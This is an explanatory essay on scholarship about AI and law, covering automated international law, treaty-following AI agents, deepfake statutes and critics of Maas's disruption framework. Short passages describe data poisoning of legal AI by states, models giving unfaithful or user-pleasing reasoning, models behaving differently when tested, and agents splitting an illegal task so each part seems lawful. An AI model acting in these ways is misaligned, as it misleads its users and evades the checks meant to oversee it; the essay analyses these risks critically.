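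Opaque reasoning is a particular problem for courts, because the losing side needs to know why it lost and whether it can appeal. Language models give reasons, but these may not be the real ones. According to Maas and Olasunkanmi, Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked models whether certain customary rules exist, and the models described the correct legal method and gave plausible answers. But when the researchers pressed them on how they had reached those answers, it emerged that the models had searched the general literature, including reports by non-profit groups, instead of looking for evidence of what states do and believe.

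O'Keefe and colleagues describe one possible remedy, representing a legal argument as a graph of explicit steps that a lawyer can inspect. Researchers have applied this approach to American trade secret law and to the right to a fair trial in the European Convention on Human Rights, and are trying to combine it with language models.

The Deeks and Hollis result also shows why people might trust such systems too much. An experienced lawyer has little reason to check the method behind an answer that looks right. Models also tend to produce the answers users want, so a government that asks whether its plan is lawful may get a strained argument that it is.

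Finally, an adversary can plant misleading material in the data used to train a system or in the sources it searches. Customary international law seems especially exposed to this kind of poisoning, because states produce the evidence for it. A government could publish hundreds of statements written mainly to make the software report that a rule exists.

Maas is currently cautious about automating international law. In a tongue-in-cheek interview with himself about his 2025 book, he says that only the "entirely, fully, completely uncontested and uncontroversial" parts are suitable. He also rules out areas where an adversary could easily fool the system with poisoned data, and areas where the monitoring that would prove compliance would also reveal military secrets (the transparency-security tradeoff).

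This allows clerical work and perhaps some technical standards, but excludes most of arms control. It is also hard to know in advance which rules are uncontested. States may agree on a rule mainly because nobody enforces it strictly, and start to dispute it once a machine enforces it strictly.

### Agents that follow the law

Maas's later work considers a different use of automation, in which an AI agent applies the law to its own conduct. O'Keefe and colleagues define law-following AI as agents that refuse both illegal orders and illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. They prefer law to a private list of moral principles because legislatures have democratic authority and courts can settle what a law means. The case is strongest for agents that work for governments, because lawsuits already restrain officials only weakly and the threat of prison or disgrace does not deter a software agent.

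Maas and Olasunkanmi extend the idea to treaties. A treaty-following agent would generally obey the state that deploys it, but refuse any action that breaks a designated treaty. Before acting, it would look for provisions that its plan might breach and work through their possible meanings. If the text were unclear, it could consult other international law or the rulings of a tribunal attached to the treaty. It would then estimate the chance of a breach and refuse if this exceeded the risk the treaty allows.

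The proposal addresses a problem of trust between states. An agent that is loyal to a government but indifferent to law might break a treaty without being ordered to, if it judged that this would help the government. Other states could not tell whether someone had ordered the breach, and might assume that someone had. If states could show that their agents would refuse to break treaties, rivals would have more reason to believe their promises, with fewer intrusive inspections.

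There are serious technical doubts. *Mind The Gap* (2026) identifies a gap in the assumption that an AI system can "reflect" on a legal question and decide to refuse. Maas and Olasunkanmi concede that a model's written reasoning may not match what it computes, and that models sometimes behave differently when they detect a test. A team of agents could also split up an illegal operation so that each agent judges its own part lawful.

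Verification may be the greatest difficulty, because a state would need to know that its rival runs the treaty-following version. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest checking the models in data centres against an approved copy, among other methods. Such checks could bring back some of the intrusive inspection the proposal was meant to reduce, although checking a model might reveal less than checking everything a government does with it.

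Maas and Olasunkanmi present their proposal as the latest step in a long history of technologies that changed how states make, monitor and enforce agreements, and argue that it requires no major change in who counts as a legal actor. They do not call it displacement, but in the terms of the 2021 paper it combines automation with replacement. The agent does a lawyer's work when it interprets the treaty. When it then refuses to do something the treaty forbids, it makes that act unavailable to the official who wanted it.

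It is still a milder form of replacement than Brownsword's golf carts, because people can read and dispute the treaty, and a proposed human tribunal could rule on hypothetical cases before an agent meets them. But agents would also have to interpret disputed terms in situations that no tribunal had considered, often on military or intelligence matters. That is hard to reconcile with Maas's advice to automate only what nobody contests, unless states settle the treaty's meaning in far more detail than they usually do.

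## Using the framework in legal research, and what critics say

Liu and colleagues included a short user guide in their 2020 article. Combined with the rest of their model, it gives a researcher a procedure with four steps:

1. Identify the affordance. State what people can now do that they previously could not do, had not noticed or were unwilling to do, and compare it with what older tools allowed.
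2. Establish who treats it as a legal problem. Name the court, legislature or regulator, and find where its members concede that existing law is not enough.
3. Sort the responses into development, displacement and destruction. Sort each response separately, because one technology can cause all three.
4. Trace what each response causes. In the Wisconsin case *State v. Loomis*, for example, a court had used the COMPAS software to assess a defendant's risk of reoffending. This was displacement, and it led to a dispute about whether judges may rely on opaque systems, which in turn called for legal development.

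### Describing a disruption and predicting one

A researcher can use the model descriptively, to study problems that a legal system already calls disruptive. A problem counts if the system's officials have said, or at least conceded, that it exceeds their current response. The researcher doesn't need to decide whether they are right. This keeps the work close to problems that lawyers recognise, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is retrospective. Much of the harm may have happened by the time a disruption is obvious to everyone.

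Scholars can also use the model predictively, to argue that something should count as disruptive although lawyers do not yet treat it that way, or that an alleged disruption is exaggerated. Such arguments need a standard from outside the legal system's current view. Liu and colleagues suggest three possible standards.

A researcher can judge government policy by three standards. The first is the regulators' own stated goals. If a government bans migration to reduce unemployment, but the main cause of unemployment is automation, the ban would fail by the government's own standard. The second is an objective criterion, such as Roger Brownsword's idea that people need certain basic conditions before they can hold or express any values. The third is ordinary political principle. A researcher might object to AI surveillance on principle even if the government that runs it sees no problem.

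Liu and colleagues do not choose between these. Stated goals seem the best place to start, because readers can check them without sharing the researcher's politics. But they help little when the goal itself is objectionable, as it may be with surveillance.

The case for prediction also rests partly on the assumptions that AI improves exponentially and law advances linearly, so that AI must eventually overtake law. Liu and colleagues say that this conclusion holds only if those assumptions do. Even then, the argument is weak because AI and law can't be measured in a common unit. Their better argument is that small, early legal changes may prevent decisions that are hard to reverse later.

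### Deepfakes worked through

Liu and colleagues argue that the first deepfake laws, which Virginia, California and China adopted in 2019, treated symptoms. In their view, lawmakers had not asked what deepfakes add beyond "cheap fakes" made with simpler tools. They add that lawmakers concentrated on video, although fake text might be more useful for political propaganda, and neglected the broader ways in which digital technology can control what people perceive. Later laws and evidence give these conclusions mixed support.

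The analysis starts with the affordance, which here is making fake sexualised images of real people. People could fake photographs long before AI, but it took skill. By 2019 an app could turn pictures of clothed women into nudes. The use was therefore already possible and known when, around the end of 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot Grok for such images. Grok mainly made it more convenient, because the tool was part of a large social network. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X in January 2026. The model accounts for this case well, since a disruptive moment can occur without a new invention.

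Legislators also returned to the subject in May 2025, when the US Take It Down Act made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or made with AI. The act gave platforms a year to set up a process for removing such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Like Virginia's law, it addresses one kind of misuse. That does not seem to make it superficial, because the image itself harms the person shown, and a more general theory of deepfakes would not remove it.

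The criticism fits election law better. California's 2019 law restricted deceptive recordings of candidates shortly before an election. The state passed further laws in 2024, and in August 2025 a federal judge struck down two of them, one because it conflicted with the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post, and the other because it conflicted with the constitutional protection of free speech. As Liu and colleagues would expect, the narrow approach had not settled the matter. However, a broader law against political deception would probably have met stronger objections of the same kind.

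China fits the article's argument less well. Its 2019 rules prohibited fake news made with AI and also required people to label AI-made audio and video. Rules in force since September 2025 cover text and images too, and require a hidden mark in the file's metadata as well as visible labels. This goes some way towards the general approach that Liu and colleagues wanted, but it does not stop a politician from dismissing a genuine recording as fake.

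*The Liar's Dividend* (*American Political Science Review*, 2025), by Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, offers some evidence on that deeper harm from five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who falsely called a scandal misinformation gained support when people had read about the scandal in text. The tactic mostly failed against video, and it did not reduce general trust in the media. These results support the article's point about text, but not its warning that the public would come to distrust all recordings. The experiments predate the best current video generators, so the result for video may not last.

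All these statutes are examples of development. Displacement may follow, because a platform with 48 hours to act has a strong reason to automate removal. Liu and colleagues mention a precedent in YouTube's Content ID, which enforces copyright automatically and has flagged videos that did not infringe. Under destruction, they suggest that deepfakes might help non-state actors challenge the authority of states over what is true. That would be a form of decline, but they give no example of it happening. They are also concerned that deepfakes could make recordings harder to use as evidence in court and in human rights investigations. They class this under development, because it could make existing law obsolete.

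The last step is to look for feedback. If a law against one harm leads automated filters to remove lawful images, the people who posted them may sue, creating a new dispute about free speech. This is a prediction from applying the model, not a finding. A researcher could test it with platforms' records of how many images they removed and later restored.

The claim that the early laws treated symptoms looks reasonable for elections but unconvincing for intimate images. It is most useful as a question to ask about each harm separately, although Liu and colleagues meant it as an argument against working case by case.

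### Questions for different kinds of scholar

Scholars of legal doctrine can ask which assumptions a rule depends on and whether AI makes them false. Rules of evidence, for example, may depend on convincing recordings being hard to fabricate. Scholars can also ask whether a court that adapts a concept for AI has changed what that concept means for humans.

Empirical researchers can ask whether judges now exclude more recordings or demand expert testimony about them, and whether this started before deepfakes became common. The answers help show whether deepfakes caused the change, because a court may have become stricter for unrelated reasons.

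Scholars of institutions can study which body takes up a problem, whether different bodies adopt compatible definitions, and whether each waits for another to act. They can draw hypotheses for this work from Maas's ten roles for AI in international law.

Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, propose a different agenda: mapping and explaining AI regulation, and judging whether it is democratic and just. Their questions include where new rules appear and which powers and interests shape them. In his framework, Maas instead starts with AI and asks what it does to law.

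### Limits its authors admit

Liu and colleagues concede that their model doesn't show which conditions make one legal response more likely than another. A researcher can use it to classify a response after the fact, but not to forecast whether a given disruption will lead to a new statute or make an existing one obsolete. They also say that recognising a disruptive moment in real time would require more detail than they provide. They leave open how legal responses affect social behaviour and values, which may in turn cause further disruption.

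They do not think these gaps make the model useless, and they are probably right about descriptive work. The gaps are more serious for predictive work, because without a firm test for a disruptive moment, two researchers who disagree about whether one has occurred have no way to settle it.

Liu and colleagues suggest applying the model to the history of the railway, wiretapping and the internet, but leave this to future work. Comparing many such cases could show whether, for instance, technologies that spread easily lead to erosion more often than those a few companies control.

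A sample of current disruptions has a selection problem. Under the model, an issue stops being disruptive once the law has settled it, so the sample will leave out the issues law handled successfully and make law look worse at adapting than it is.

### How other scholars have received it

The main reviews of the framework are of Maas's 2025 book. Rayón-Viña praises its account of governance disruption for "great diagnostic clarity", but thinks it says too little about power. Maas pays relatively little attention to who gains and who loses from each reform, and doesn't explain in much detail why those who profit from opacity or rapid change would accept limits on themselves. This criticism is fair, because the framework's most pessimistic predictions depend on politics. A researcher who names political deadlock as a cause of erosion still has to find out who is blocking what, and why.

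Rayón-Viña also doubts that many public administrations have the staff for such an analysis, and asks who would pay for the experts needed to translate it for them. She concludes that somebody still has to turn the theory into an empirical research agenda and workable negotiating strategies. Maas admits that the book leaves "a whole bunch of unanswered questions and gaps", and recommends it as a reference for people who take on the next questions.

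Other scholars seem to cite the framework more often than they apply it. Tallberg and colleagues cite Maas when they say that lawmakers can reinterpret existing rules to cover AI or create a new legal framework. They use this idea to map regulation and do not study how AI disrupts law.

In *Does Digitalization Change International Law Structurally?*, Burchardt (2023) cites Maas's 2019 article as an example of the "disruption" approach, but prefers a less normatively loaded approach that traces changes in the actors, norms and values of international law. The objection has some force, because "development" sounds like progress and "destruction" like loss, even though the erosion of an unjust rule might be welcome. Burchardt also distinguishes changes that digital technology triggers from those it fosters alongside other causes. Users of Maas's framework could adopt that distinction and still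 keep the three categories.

### The extension to changing values

Maas and the philosopher Jeroen Hopster have developed these ideas the most. *The technology triad* (Hopster and Maas, 2023) begins by distinguishing first-order problems, which people can solve with the norms they already have, from second-order disruptions, which put the norms themselves in doubt. How to apply the laws of war to an autonomous weapon is a first-order question. But if nobody is responsible for what the weapon does, the idea of just conduct in war may no longer apply to it, and the disruption is second-order.

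Ethicists tend to study how technology and values shape each other, while lawyers tend to study how technology and law shape each other. Hopster and Maas argue that both groups miss indirect effects. For example, AI may change a value that a law depends on, or lead to a law that then changes the value. They propose that researchers identify a second-order disruption, compare what ethicists and lawyers have said about it, and combine the two accounts to look for indirect effects and decide which problems are most urgent.

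Hopster and Maas use privacy as their historical example. Digital technology had put pressure on the idea of privacy as secrecy. In 2016, the European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Hopster and Maas argue in practice protects something closer to the "appropriate flow" of information. In their view, the law redirected a change in values that technology had begun, when one might have expected privacy to fade as a value.

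This is plausible, but it mainly shows that the law's idea of privacy changed. To show that the regulation also changed the public's idea, a researcher would need evidence such as surveys from before and after 2016, ideally compared with surveys from a country that had no similar law. Hopster and Maas describe their case studies as indicative and incomplete.

Hopster and Maas use generative AI as a forward-looking example. People who use a language model may get the blame for its bad output but little credit for its good output. As more jobs consist of supervising such models, workers may find it harder to claim an achievement as their own. Hopster and Maas suggest that this could change how people value work and eventually require updates to employment law. Similarly, if AI makes artistic skill widely available, people may value creativity differently and reopen the question of what intellectual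 property law should protect.

Hopster and Maas's article partly fills a gap in the 2020 model by including values in the feedback, but it does not supply the test for disruption that the model also lacks. They say the line between first-order and second-order effects can be ambiguous, and that differences between national legal systems may not match broader changes in values.

In *A Social Disruptiveness-Based Approach to AI Governance*, Marchiori, Hopster and colleagues (2025) apply this work to the EU's AI Act, which imposes stricter rules on riskier systems. They argue that the Act can overlook "soft impacts" such as changes in norms and concepts, and want to supplement it with measures such as public debate and new institutions. They draw on Hopster and Maas's account of "hard problems" that cast doubt on existing principles and law. The paper uses the work rather than just citing it,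 but Hopster is a co-author, so it is weak evidence of independent uptake. It also develops the ethical side of the work more than Maas's three categories.

### The objection from critical international law

Some critical international lawyers distrust the idea of repairing law after a technological shock. Johns and Noll don't aim their criticism at Maas, but in *Introduction to the Symposium on Critical International Law and Technology* they describe some scholarship in the field as "solutionist" because it looks for answers that will restore order after the "upset[s]" technology causes. They take the word "upset" from a 1973 article by Louis Sohn.

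This criticism applies only partly to the framework. Liu and colleagues also distrust quick repairs that restore the old balance. But they hope to make legal doctrine more resilient to future shocks, and their idea of a disruptive moment implies a fairly sharp departure from the ordinary working of the law. Critical scholars would question whether that stable order ever existed. In Johns and Noll's account, the meaning of law is never settled, so lawyers have to keep producing any appearance of certainty, and digital technology adds another layer at which they may fail.

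Critical scholars also look for harm in what stays the same. In an essay introduced by Johns and Noll, Priya Gupta argues that states and international organisations entrench existing racial hierarchies when they automate border control, policing and financial assessment. A researcher who looked only for breaks with the past could miss this.

Another symposium essay, by Lovisa Häckner Posse and Hedvig Lärka, raises a problem for using the model descriptively. They find that databases play an important part in the work of Swedish migration courts, but that the courts do not acknowledge this, which preserves the traditional picture of how judges decide. In Maas's terms this looks like displacement, but a researcher who relied on the legal system's own judgment of whether anything has changed would miss it.
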